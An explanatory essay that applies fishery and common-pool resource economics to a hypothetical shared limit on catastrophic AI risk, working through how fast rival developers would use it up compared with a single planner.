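# How Rival AI Developers Deplete a Shared Catastrophic Risk Allowance

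## A shared limit on catastrophic AI risk as a common resource

A risk allowance is the total probability of AI catastrophe that a society has decided to accept over some period. Catastrophe here means something on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The allowance is a stock, like the oil in a field. A developer uses up some of it each time it trains or releases a system that might cause a catastrophe, and the amount it uses in one period is its draw.

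The idea of a shared limit comes from ordinary risk management. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define "risk tolerance" as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, and they want regulators to set it through democratic processes. Because the limit is an aggregate, it has to cover all developers together. If several competing companies share it, each has a reason to use it before the others do. Economists have studied this kind of race since the 1950s, mostly in fisheries.

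Suppose a company releases a new model in March, before it has finished testing the safeguards, and the early release carries a 10 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Even if nothing goes wrong, the remaining allowance shrinks by 10 in 10,000, because society agreed to a total amount of risk over the period and the company has now taken some of it. In return, the company gets its revenue and its lead over rivals some months earlier. More testing would use less of the allowance but delay the release.

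### The running example

In this example, one, two or five identical developers share a catastrophic risk allowance of 1%, or 100 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Whatever they don't use in one year carries over to the next, but the allowance is never refilled, and once it reaches zero every developer must stop doing anything that adds risk. The 1% figure keeps the arithmetic simple and isn't meant as the right level.

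Adding independent risks this small gives almost exactly the right total. If five developers each run an independent risk of 0.2%, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.998⁵, or 0.996%, while simple addition gives 1%. However many developers divide the 100 basis points among themselves, the gap stays below half a basis point. If their accidents are linked, the sum still cannot be lower than the true total, so adding errs on the side of caution. Addition fails for large risks. Ten independent risks of 5% combine to 40%, but adding them gives 50%.

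In economics, a common pool is a stock that several users can draw from, where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Open access is the extreme case, in which anyone may enter and take without limit. An allowance shared by five licensed developers is a common pool but not open access, because newcomers cannot freely join.

The planner is an imagined single decision-maker who maximises the sum of all the developers' benefits. The benchmark for overspending is the planner's path, the schedule of draws the planner would choose. A lone developer has nobody to race, so it follows the planner's path of its own accord. The benchmark takes the 1% as given, so it cannot be used to judge whether 1% was a wise figure. The public's stake is reflected only in the size of the allowance.

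Discounting means giving less weight to benefits that come later. The discount factor in the example is 0.95 a year, so a benefit worth 100 today counts as 95 if it arrives next year, about 60 if it arrives in ten years, and 50 if it arrives in roughly thirteen and a half. This encourages developers to use the allowance sooner. But a developer puts the year's first basis point into its most valuable project, the next into a slightly less valuable one, and so on, so using the whole allowance at once is wasteful. Economists call this decline in value the curvature of benefits and measure it with a number written η. When η is 1, doubling a year's draw halves the value of the next basis point.

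### Gordon, Scott and Hardin

People noticed the basic problem before there was a theory of it. In 1919, two US government biologists wrote that if an Alaskan fish canner leaves some fish to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he spares. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes this as the earliest clear statement of the problem he could find.

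The theory came from H. Scott Gordon, a Canadian economist who studied Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for the government in the summer of 1951. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), he found that the catch had not risen in years, while the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. The fishermen were poor and were working harder to catch the same amount of fish.

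Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced this to the fishing grounds having no owner. In his model, the fish population P shrinks as the catch L grows, so P = a − bL. The catch depends on fishing effort E and on the population, so L = cEP. Each unit of effort costs q. Combining the two equations gives L = acE/(1 + bcE), so the catch rises with effort, but each added unit of effort adds less.

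A single owner of the grounds would add boats until the extra catch from one more boat just covered its cost. In an open fishery, newcomers join as long as the average boat's catch exceeds the cost of a boat. Solving the equations for both cases shows that free entry leads to 1 + √(ac/q) times as much effort as the owner would choose, where ac/q is roughly the catch of the first boat on untouched grounds divided by the cost of running it.

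Suppose each boat costs 2.5 to run and E boats together catch fish worth 100E/(10 + E). The owner runs 10 boats, which catch 50 and make a profit of 25. An eleventh boat would catch 4.76, giving its skipper a profit of 2.26, but 2.38 of that catch would otherwise have gone to the other ten boats. The total catch would therefore rise by only 2.38, less than the boat costs to run. Under free entry, the skipper goes out anyway, and others follow until 30 boats catch 75 at a cost of 75, leaving no profit.

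Gordon's result that profit falls to zero depends on unlimited entry by identical boats. Karpoff points out that some profit survives when fishers differ in skill or costs, and that two competitors are enough to waste part of it. AI has closer to two competitors than thirty. Gordon's result is therefore the extreme case, and cases with only a few players need game theory, in particular a model of rival fishing nations known as the fish war. Economists have published that model for fish, but no paper appears to solve it for AI developers with a shared risk allowance, so any figure for AI comes from applying the fishery result.

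Anthony Scott replied in 1955 with *The Fishery: The Objectives of Sole Ownership*, which asked what a sole owner would do differently. According to *Tribute to Anthony Scott*, a speech that one of his co-authors gave for the article's fiftieth anniversary, an owner who cares only about the current season would do nothing differently. In the equation L = cEP, the population P hardly changes within one season, so each boat lands the same catch however many others are out, and the owner has no reason to hold any back. (Gordon's equations compare settled states, after the population has adjusted.) The owner has a reason to limit fishing only if he considers how this year's catch will reduce next year's. The same is true of a risk allowance. A planner with no interest in next year would use it up as fast as any group of rivals. The difference between the planner and the rivals depends entirely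 on how much the planner values the future, so the example's answers will be sensitive to the discount factor.

The famous version came last, in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share the damage. He therefore adds the animal, and so does every other herdsman. Hardin was an ecologist worried about population growth, and Parent and colleagues note that he apparently did not connect his thesis with the fisheries literature.

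Karpoff thinks this did lasting harm. In his reading, Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited carrying capacity, when the real cause is that no user has the right to keep the others out. Blaming freedom leads people to propose rules and prohibitions rather than the quotas they might own and trade if they saw the problem as missing ownership. The criticism is a little hard on Hardin, who did mention private property as a cure for overgrazing and included taxes and parking meters in his "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained instead that economists had confused a free-for-all with the institutions communities have used since prehistory to hold resources in common under working rules. Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, uses the more careful phrase "unmanaged commons". On that reading, sharing a risk allowance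 need not ruin it, and the outcome depends largely on who may draw on it and on what terms.

### With a cap and without one

Hardin also saw that people can abuse a commons by putting something in, such as sewage, as well as by taking something out. This is the most important distinction for AI risk, but it is easy to miss because in both cases companies race and everyone ends up worse off.

Suppose a regulator enforces a cap of 100 basis points on the total risk from two developers, A and B. If A draws 60, the regulator stops B at 40, much as fish caught by one boat are no longer available to another. The total risk stays at or below 1% however much each developer wants to draw, but a race reduces the value society gets for that 1%. The developers use up the allowance on hurried releases in the first few years and have nothing left for a later system that would have done far more good per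 basis point.

Without the cap, A's draw of 60 basis points does not limit B, which can still draw 60, 100 or 300. As in the sewage example, A's draw harms everyone, including A, in this case by lowering the odds of survival. If B also draws 60, the total is 120 basis points, and nothing in the arrangement keeps it from rising further.

Under the cap, B can use the 10 basis points of risk that A forgoes, just as other canners can take the fish that one canner spares, so A's restraint makes the world safer only if B leaves them unused too. Without a cap, the 10 basis points stay forgone unless B responds by taking more risk. A capped developer hurries because a rival may use the allowance first, whereas an uncapped one takes too much risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. The uncapped developer may still hold back somewhat because, unlike a factory upstream, it cannot escape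 the hazard it creates.

A cap that nobody enforces belongs with the second case, and so does the situation in the United States in September 2026. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) described a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, with no mandatory national framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that they paused development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. A company that pauses like this loses ground to its rivals but frees no quota for them, because no quota exists.

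### Whether anyone has set such an allowance

As of late 2026, no government, standards body or laboratory is known to have set a numerical limit on the probability of AI catastrophe for several developers to share, although some efforts have come close.

Developers cannot divide a shared risk limit among themselves if it specifies only how severe a harm may be and not how likely. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues wrote that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance. By the end of that year Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found none that expressed its tolerance as probability times severity. Several do put numbers on severity. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people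 die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues could not tell how likely such an event may be before OpenAI stops. A draft US bill from Anthropic has the same gap. It would let the government shut down a rogue model when at least 50 people face imminent serious harm or death, with $1 billion of property damage as another trigger, as Novara Media reported in *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

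More often, developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these thresholds as a proxy for risk and lists how to measure the risk that accumulates across all developers as an unsolved problem. Without such a measure, nobody could track how much of a shared allowance had been used.

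Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. That is at least ten times the allowance in the running example, but it is one researcher's estimate of the danger, and no public body has agreed to accept that level of risk. The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that bind all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds. Those limits would cover every such provider, but a red line forbids a kind of conduct outright and leaves no amount of risk to use up. *CENTRY* (2026) has a literal "risk budget", in which unused budget in one part can offset an overrun in another. This arithmetic is right for a common pool, but the parts are the datasets, hardware and models of an AI system, which do not compete with each other.

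Advocates of numerical limits usually point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators already set them. The US aviation authority allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must keep the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million per reactor-year. At that limit, the example's 1% equals the risk from 10,000 reactor-years. These are impressive precedents for putting a number on acceptable risk but poor ones for sharing a limit, because each sets a rate per machine. One airline's flights don't reduce another's allowance, and a country that builds twice as many reactors accepts about twice the risk.

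Proposals for AI can contain the same ambiguity. Campos and colleagues give an example tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that "an LLM" (large language model) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the limit covers all models together, it is a shared allowance that renews each year. If it applies to each model separately, five developers just under the limit, with independent risks, would together create about a 41% chance per year that at least one model enables such damage.

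An exception may still exist, most likely in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, state laws such as California's SB-53, or the 2026 revisions of the companies' frameworks.

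## How fast rivals spend the allowance compared with a single planner

Nobody has set a shared risk allowance, but economists' models predict how fast rivals would use one up. In the simplest model, each user takes a constant fraction of what is left. That fraction depends on the number of users, their discount factor and η, the curvature of benefits, and is the same whether the stock is 100 basis points or 1,000.

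### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models the repeated disputes between countries over fishing rights. Two countries fish the same waters once a year. If a season opens with a stock of x and the countries catch c₁ and c₂, the remaining fish breed, and the next season opens with a stock of (x − c₁ − c₂)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Stocks are measured as fractions of the full stock, which is the size of the stock when nobody fishes. If α is 0.5, a quarter of the full stock left in the water grows to half by the next season.

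Each country has a discount factor β and gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of its own catch, so η is 1. One country's catch affects the other only by changing how many fish remain.

Each country follows a rule that sets its catch for every possible stock of fish. The two rules form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each depends only on the current state, which here is the stock, and neither country could gain by departing from its rule at any point. Levhari and Mirman found the equilibrium by working backwards from a final season, in which the countries divide whatever is left. Each country can then work out what a fish saved in the season before would be worth to it and choose that season's catch accordingly. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season. As the final season moves further into the future, the catch settles at a constant fraction of the stock.

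Amir and Nannerup (2000) set out the algebra in full in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. A planner who runs both fleets catches a fraction 1 − αβ of the stock each year. Two rivals together catch 2(1 − αβ)/(2 − αβ), which is always more. In the long run the stock settles at (αβ)^(α/(1−α)) under the planner and at (αβ/(2 − αβ))^(α/(1−α)) under the rivals.

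With α at 0.5 and β at 0.95, the planner catches 52.5% of the fish each year and the stock settles at 0.475. The rivals catch 68.9% and the stock settles at 0.311. Because the stock is smaller, their yearly catch is 0.214, 14% less than the planner's 0.249.

The rivals overfish because part of whatever one country saves becomes the other's catch next year. Amir and Nannerup show that the gap between the rivals and a single planner disappears if both countries must commit to a full schedule of catches at the start, and that threats of retaliation can close some or all of it.

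### From a fishery to an allowance

If α is 1, the fish that the countries leave carry over unchanged and nothing regrows. The fishery then behaves like the risk allowance in the running example. It has no steady state above zero, and the only remaining question is how quickly the users run it down.

The rule for more than two users has also been published. Denisova and Garnaev (2008), in *Fish Wars*, extended the model to any number of countries, and the machine-learning paper *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) solves that version as a worked example for α below 1. This section applies these results by treating the stock as AI risk. The derivation for an allowance is short enough to give in full.

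Suppose n developers share the allowance and each draws a fraction a of what is left every year. A fraction 1 − na then carries over to the next year. Since every draw is a constant share of the remainder, each developer's draw shrinks at the same pace as the allowance:

next year's draw ÷ this year's draw = 1 − na

Now suppose one developer considers putting off a tiny amount of risk until next year. With logarithmic benefits, that amount is worth 1/(this year's draw) per unit if the developer uses it now. If it waits, the other n − 1 developers each take a fraction a of what it saved, which leaves it with 1 − (n − 1)a. Each unit of that is worth 1/(next year's draw), and the developer multiplies by β because the benefit comes a year later. In equilibrium it cannot gain by moving risk in either direction, so

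1/(this year's draw) = β[1 − (n − 1)a]/(next year's draw)

which rearranges to

next year's draw ÷ this year's draw = β[1 − (n − 1)a]

The two expressions for the same ratio must be equal, so 1 − na = β[1 − (n − 1)a]. Solving for a gives

a = (1 − β)/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − β))

With a single developer this is 1 − β, the planner's fraction. With α set to 1, the formula in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* is the same. (The paper adds that the stock tends to zero, which is right for an allowance but wrong for its fishery, where α is below 1 and the stock settles at a positive level.)

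In the running example β is 0.95, so the planner draws 5% of the remaining allowance each year. With two rivals, each draws 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, for a total of 9.5%. With five, each draws 0.05/1.20, or 4.2%, for a total of 20.8%. After ten years, about 60 of the original 100 basis points remain under the planner, 37 with two rivals and 10 with five. The planner takes thirteen and a half years to use half the allowance, while five rivals take three years.

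Each of the five developers draws 4.2 basis points in the first year, while the planner would have given each of them only 1. None of them looks especially reckless, since a lone developer would draw 5.

When η is 1, the formula implies that n rivals run down the allowance exactly as a single owner would if its discount rate were n times as high. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5.3% a year (1/0.95 − 1), so two rivals behave like an owner who discounts at 10.5%, and five like one who discounts at 26.3%. Twenty rivals would use 51% of the allowance in the first year, and a hundred would use 84%. With unlimited entry, rivals would use the whole allowance immediately, which is the open-access extreme that Gordon studied.

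The same percentages show how fast an allowance would have to grow to survive. Suppose a regulator paid interest on unspent risk, accepting a larger total in exchange for thrift. Amir and Nannerup point out that with logarithmic benefits the growth rate has no effect on the fraction each user takes. A planner would therefore preserve the allowance forever at any interest rate above 5.3%, but two rivals would run it down unless the rate exceeded 10.5%, and five unless it exceeded 26.3%. (Amir and Nannerup print the growth formulas for the planner and the rivals the wrong way round. These figures use the corrected versions.)

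### What the race costs the developers

Racing reduces the benefit to the developers but leaves the total risk at 1%, because an enforced cap holds it there. On the planner's path, each of five developers draws 1 basis point in the first year, and its draw then shrinks by 5% a year. In the race, each developer's draw starts at 4.2 basis points and shrinks by 21% a year. A racing developer draws more than it would under the planner for the first eight years and less from the ninth year on. In the twenty-first year it draws 0.04 basis points, compared with 0.36 on the planner's path.

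One way to measure the damage is to find the smaller allowance that would leave each developer equally well off if a planner managed it and divided every year's draw equally. If a developer draws a fraction a of an allowance that starts at x, its discounted benefits add up to

log(ax)/(1 − β) + β log(1 − na)/(1 − β)²

The first term reflects the size of the opening draw, and the second reflects how quickly later draws shrink. Equating the planner's total with the racers' total gives the fraction of the allowance that the planner would need:

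n/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − β))^(1/(1−β))

For two rivals this is 2/1.05²⁰, or 0.75, so racing hurts each of them as much as losing about 25% of the allowance. Amir and Nannerup's formulas for the value of each path give the same figure when α is 1. For five rivals it is 5/1.2²⁰, or 0.13, a loss of about 87%. A regulator who could hold five developers to the planner's path could therefore cut the allowance from 1% to 0.13% and leave all of them as well off as when they raced for the full amount.

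That figure depends heavily on the distant future. About four-fifths of the five developers' net loss comes after the thirtieth year, when they share less than a tenth of a basis point and the logarithm assigns very low values to such tiny draws. Few people would trust a model of the AI industry that far ahead.

Most of the result does not depend on the far future. Suppose the allowance lasts ten years and any unused risk then lapses. Working backwards from the tenth year gives a first-year draw of 12.5% of the allowance for the planner, 22% for two rivals and 42% for five. Each developer's loss from racing is then equivalent to 18% of the allowance with two developers and 70% with five. These losses are smaller than with the longer horizon but still large, especially with five developers.

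### Patience

More patient rivals use the allowance more slowly. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, prove this for a stock that never regrows, and also prove that more rivals use it faster. Their proof covers η between 0 and 1, and both results also hold for the logarithmic formula, where η equals 1. Under that formula, five rivals draw 20.8% a year when β is 0.95, 4.8% when it is 0.99, and 56% when it is 0.80.

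But the loss from racing grows as developers become more patient. Five rivals lose the equivalent of 74% of the allowance at a discount factor of 0.80 and 90% at 0.99, with the loss at 0.95 only slightly below that. Patient developers do less damage to the future each year, but they care more about that damage. At a discount factor of 0 the loss vanishes, which fits Scott's observation that an owner who cares only about the current season behaves like everyone else.

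Real developers will differ in patience, and Mitra and Sorger show that in a two-player race the more patient one gets less. Suppose one developer has a discount factor of 0.95 and its rival, perhaps short of cash, has one of 0.80. With logarithmic benefits, the patient developer draws 4.0% of the remaining allowance each year and its rival draws 19.2%. The patient developer ends up with 17 of the 100 basis points and its rival with 83.

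This weakens the hope that a cautious company can slow the race by setting an example. Its caution reduces the total draw a little, from 33% a year for two developers with factors of 0.80 to 23% for the mixed pair, but the less patient company still uses most of the allowance.

### Curvature

So far η has been 1. With a lower value, a developer loses less by bunching its risky projects into one year, and with a higher value it loses more. Mitra and Sorger solve the game for any η between 0 and 1. The derivation is the one above, except that an extra unit of risk is now worth 1/(draw)^η, and the condition for equilibrium becomes

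(1 − na)^η = β[1 − (n − 1)a]

At an η of 0.5, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 would draw 9.75% of the remaining allowance each year. Two rivals together draw about 48%, which leaves them 52 basis points after one year and 27 after two. After ten years they have less than a fifth of a basis point left, while the planner would still have 36.

The table shows the share of the remaining allowance used each year for three values of η. The last two columns express each developer's loss from racing as an equivalent cut in the allowance. Mitra and Sorger's proof does not cover η = 2, but the same condition still describes an equilibrium there.

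| η | Planner's draw | Two rivals' draw | Five rivals' draw | Loss to each of two | Loss to each of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.75% | 48% | 95% | 52% | 85% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 25% | 87% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 11% | 44% |

The curvature of benefits, η, matters more than anything else in the model. With an η of 2, five rivals still have 65 basis points after ten years, compared with the planner's 77, and an observer might not notice that they were racing. With an η of 0.5, they use almost the whole allowance in the first year. Although the five draw only slightly faster than the planner at an η of 2, each still loses the equivalent of 44% of the allowance, because strong curvature makes small later draws so harmful.

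Nobody can look up η for an AI company. If being first with a new system brings most of the reward, the benefit of extra risk may stay high until the company secures its lead, which would suggest a low η. A company with a few excellent projects and many mediocre ones would have a high η. The logarithmic case lies between these two and is easy to calculate with, but neither property is evidence that it fits AI.

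A low η also limits how much patience slows depletion. With logarithmic benefits, the yearly draw falls towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Mitra and Sorger show that when η is below (n − 1)/n, rivals still draw a substantial fraction even if they don't discount the future at all. Five developers with an η of 0.5 who cared as much about 2100 as about next year would together draw 94% of the allowance in the first year. A single owner who doesn't discount has no best plan, because it can always do better by spreading its draws more thinly. The rivals do have an equilibrium, because each expects the others to take whatever it saves.

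### When developers can act at any moment

Yearly decisions are a convenience. If developers can adjust their draws continuously, each draws at a rate of

a = ρ/(1 − n(1 − η))

where a is now the fraction of the remaining allowance that it uses per year and ρ is the discount rate. For a discount factor of 0.95, the continuous discount rate is about 5.1%. The survey by Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, contains the same formula for a related game in which people run down a common resource while building up private capital.

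When η is 1, the formula gives a = ρ for each developer, close to the yearly result. With two rivals, each draws at twice the discount rate when η is 0.75, five times when it is 0.6, and ten times when it is 0.55. At 0.5 the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined.

To see why, consider how one developer responds to the others. If each of its rivals draws at rate a, its own best rate is

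ρ/η + [(n − 1)(1 − η)/η]a

A rival's draws make saving less rewarding for a developer, because the rival takes part of whatever the developer leaves. They also leave the developer with less in the future, which gives it a reason to save. With logarithmic benefits (η = 1), these effects cancel, and the developer's best rate of drawing equals its discount rate, ρ, whatever the others do. When η is lower, the first effect is stronger, so when one developer draws faster, the others do too.

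If each developer responds to a one-point increase with an increase of less than one point, the responses die down and the developers reach an equilibrium. There is no equilibrium once the bracketed term reaches 1. With two developers and an η of 0.5, for example, each wants to draw about ten percentage points faster than the other, and no pair of rates can satisfy both. With n developers, the bracketed term reaches 1 when η falls to (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two developers and 0.8 for five. Mitra and Sorger report that Clemhout and Wan's 1989 study of the continuous game needed η to be above this level.

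With yearly decisions, the same developers do have an equilibrium, because each must wait until the next year to respond, which slows their spending. Two rivals with an η of 0.5 use 48% of the allowance in a year if they decide once a year. They use 72% if they decide every quarter and 89% if they decide every month. With logarithmic benefits, switching from yearly to quarterly decisions raises the yearly total only from 9.5% to 9.7%. AI companies make release decisions much more often than once a year, so the yearly figures for low values of η probably understate how fast rivals would use the allowance.

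In practice some physical limit would stop the escalation, such as the number of chips or engineers a company has. Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, caps each user's rate of extraction and studies cases where η is at or below (n − 1)/n. He proves that everyone extracting at the cap until nothing is left is an equilibrium if the users are numerous enough, impatient enough or able to extract fast enough. His resource regrows, but without regrowth his condition holds for every η in that range. Two developers who could each draw at most 20 basis points a year would then both draw at that rate and use up the 1% in two and a half years.

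### Other equilibria and lumpy draws

The developers might not settle on constant fractions. Long notes that games over an exhaustible common stock generally have one equilibrium with constant fractions and a continuum of others with more complicated rules. One of his examples is a pesticide's effectiveness, which farmers use up together because each spraying breeds a little resistance. It resembles a risk allowance more closely than fish do because it is a shared limit with no physical substance. In the continuous-time version of that model, many of the equilibria exhaust the stock in finite time.

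Sorger also finds equilibria in which rivals deplete the resource more slowly. If a stock regrows quickly enough, rivals can keep it close to the planner's long-run level for an arbitrarily long time before they overuse it. This result doesn't apply to an allowance that is never refilled. For logarithmic benefits, Levhari and Mirman's method of working backwards from a last season leads to the constant fractions, which is a good reason to prefer them as a prediction. It is a weaker reason to trust any exact percentage, because real companies may not reason that way.

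The models also leave out AI developers' competition for customers. In the fish war, a developer's benefit depends only on its own draw, but a company that releases a model first may take customers from its rivals as well as use up some of their allowance. This gives it another reason to hurry, which the 9.5% and 20.8% figures don't include.

With logarithmic benefits, additional risk becomes more valuable as draws shrink, so developers always save a little and the allowance never quite runs out. This assumes that draws can be arbitrarily small, but a company cannot release a hundredth of a model. Suppose the smallest useful release carries a risk of 2 basis points. Under the formula, each of five rivals draws 4.2 basis points in the first year but only 1.6 in the fifth, which is too little for a release. The planner would face the same problem from the first year, when each developer's share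 is 1 basis point, but could let the developers take turns.

Rivals without an agreement have no such option. If 10 basis points remain and the next important system needs all 10, a company that spends another year on testing may lose them to a competitor. The smooth formula leaves out cases where one system uses everything that remains, so it probably understates the rush as the allowance nears its end.

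## Why rivals who can watch each other spend earlier and invest less in safety

Five rivals in the running example use 21% of the remaining allowance each year because each expects the others to take part of whatever it saves. The others can take it only if they see how much is left and adjust their draws to it. Suppose instead that every developer commits at the start to a fixed schedule of draws for all future years. Economists call an equilibrium in such schedules an open-loop equilibrium.

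If developer A now puts off a basis point until next year, its rivals still draw exactly what their schedules list, and the whole basis point is there when A comes back for it. With logarithmic benefits, A is content with its schedule when

1/(this year's draw) = β/(next year's draw)

so its draw shrinks by 5% a year, as on the planner's path. This is why commitment closed the gap in the fish war, and Amir and Nannerup add that the result extends to other benefit functions and to unequal users. They also point out an odd pattern in what players can observe. Rivals do best when they see nothing after the start, worst when they see only the remaining stock, and better again when they also remember who took what.

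### The fight over shares

Binding schedules work like dividing the stock between the rivals. Once B has committed to draws that total 50 basis points, the other 50 are effectively A's, so A has no reason to hurry.

But the shares need not be 50 each. If B's schedule adds up to 10 basis points, A's best reply is to spread 90 over time, starting with 4.5 in the first year, while B starts with 0.5. Neither can gain by changing its schedule alone. Every other division is also an equilibrium, and the combined draw in any given year is the same under all of them. Amir and Nannerup avoid this problem by considering only equal shares. Real developers would compete to claim a large total before the schedules became binding, and if a regulator responded to excessive claims by cutting them all in proportion, every developer would inflate its claim.

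Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could use such schedules in place of negotiated quotas, partly because no one gains by cheating alone while the others keep to their schedules. This also holds for a risk allowance if benefits are logarithmic, because a developer that overdraws will eventually empty the pool, and a year without any draw counts as an infinite loss.

The equilibrium in which each developer keeps to its schedule fails when η, the curvature of benefits, is below (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of developers. Suppose there are five developers with an η of 0.5, each scheduled to use a fifth of the allowance. One of them can draw at nearly four times its scheduled rate and exhaust the whole allowance in ten years. It gets nothing after that, but its discounted benefits are still about 25% higher than if it had kept to its schedule, because it has used risk that the other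 four were saving. To prevent this, a regulator would have to stop each developer at its own limit, which is much more work than collecting schedules. *On the Oligopolistic Extraction of Non-renewable Common-Pool Resources* (1986) derives a condition that any equilibrium in a simple model of this kind must meet, which seriously undermines several earlier claims that equilibria exist.

Schedules also leave no room for learning. In his survey *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields* (2001), Amir calls open-loop equilibria, in which players fix their schedules in advance, "essentially meaningless" for games that involve chance. AI developers don't know how dangerous their systems will be in ten years or which will be worth the risk, so they would want to revise any schedule they signed.

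### How long the commitment lasts

Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, studied how the length of users' commitments affects extraction. According to Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2012), in *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas*, Reinganum and Stokey showed that users should extract efficiently if they can jointly commit to extraction paths over the whole horizon. Shorter commitments are more relevant to AI, since no company would sign a permanent one.

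The logarithmic model can supply an answer for those. Suppose the developers sign binding schedules for T years, then look at what remains and sign new ones. Within each term they spread their draws efficiently. What they leave at the end is open to everyone again, so each claims too much at the signing. The formula for yearly decisions still works, with β^T in place of β. Each developer claims

(1 − β^T)/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − β^T))

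of whatever remains when the schedules are signed.

After ten years, five rival developers who decide every year have 10 of the original 100 basis points of the allowance left, while the planner would have 60. The developers would have 17 left if they committed to five-year schedules, 23 with ten-year schedules and 44 with twenty-year schedules. Even a ten-year commitment, which is very long for an AI company, therefore closes only about a quarter of the gap with the planner.

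### Drawing early so that rivals draw less

Harstad and Liski (2012), in *Games and Resources*, show the incentive to hurry in a two-period model. Users draw from a common stock in each period, and the value they all place on whatever remains at the end stands in for all later periods.

Suppose two developers share a risk allowance of 100 basis points over two periods. Each developer's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of its early draw, its late draw and what remains of the allowance at the end, with no discounting. The planner has each developer draw a sixth of the allowance in each period, leaving a third. If the rivals must fix both draws at the start, each draws a fifth in each period, leaving a fifth.

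The developers choose differently if they can see each other's early draws before choosing their late ones. In the second period, each developer draws until another basis point is worth as much to it as one left in the pool. If R is the amount left after the first period, the two late draws and the final remainder are therefore each R/3. Anticipating this, each developer chooses its early draw x to maximise log x + 2 log R, apart from a constant, which gives 1/x = 2/R. Both draw the same amount early, so R = 1 − 2x. Each developer therefore draws a quarter of the allowance early and a sixth late, and a sixth remains.

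The table gives these results in basis points and adds the case of five developers.

| | Early draw, each of two | Late draw, each of two | Left by two | Early draw, each of five | Late draw, each of five | Left by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Rivals with fixed schedules | 20 | 20 | 20 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Rivals who respond | 25 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

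A draws more early because B responds by drawing less later. If A draws three extra basis points early, R falls by three, and A's late draw, B's late draw and the final remainder each fall by one. B's smaller late draw therefore offsets a third of A's extra draw. With five developers, the four rivals together offset two-thirds of it. Every developer has the same incentive, so they all draw early and none gains an advantage. With two developers, each is as badly off as if 9% of the allowance had been lost under the planner, compared with 5% when schedules are fixed. With five, the equivalent losses are 40% and 20%.

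Fixed schedules restored the planner's path in the fish war, but they don't here because they end while something valuable is still left in the pool. Each developer ignores the other's interest in what remains. The ten-year schedules have the same problem.

In Harstad and Liski's general version, users draw early until the benefit of one more unit equals

[1 − (n − 1)/(n + w″/v″)] × v′

where v′ is the value to one user of another unit left at the end, v″ measures how quickly that value changes as the remainder grows, and w″ does the same for the benefit of late draws. (The printed formula has a stray v′ inside the bracket, which this version omits.) The fraction inside the bracket is the part of an extra early draw that rivals make up for by drawing less later. In the example w″ and v″ are equal, so it is 1/3 for two developers and 2/3 for five.

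The incentive to spend early depends on scarcity. If each unit left at the end is worth the same no matter how many remain, rivals don't react to an early draw and the incentive disappears. AI developers without an enforced cap are roughly in this position, because one more basis point of catastrophic risk does about as much expected harm when the total is 60 basis points as when it is 20. They still take too much risk, but they have little reason to take it early to discourage their rivals.

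The incentive to spend early can reverse. Suppose the next important system will need 40 basis points, so a remainder of 30 is nearly worthless. A developer that leaves more in the pool early on may then persuade its rivals to do the same. Harstad and Liski think this pattern is plausible for resources close to depletion, and warn that such games can have several equilibria, including some where everyone saves and some where everyone grabs what they can.

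### Safety research and compute

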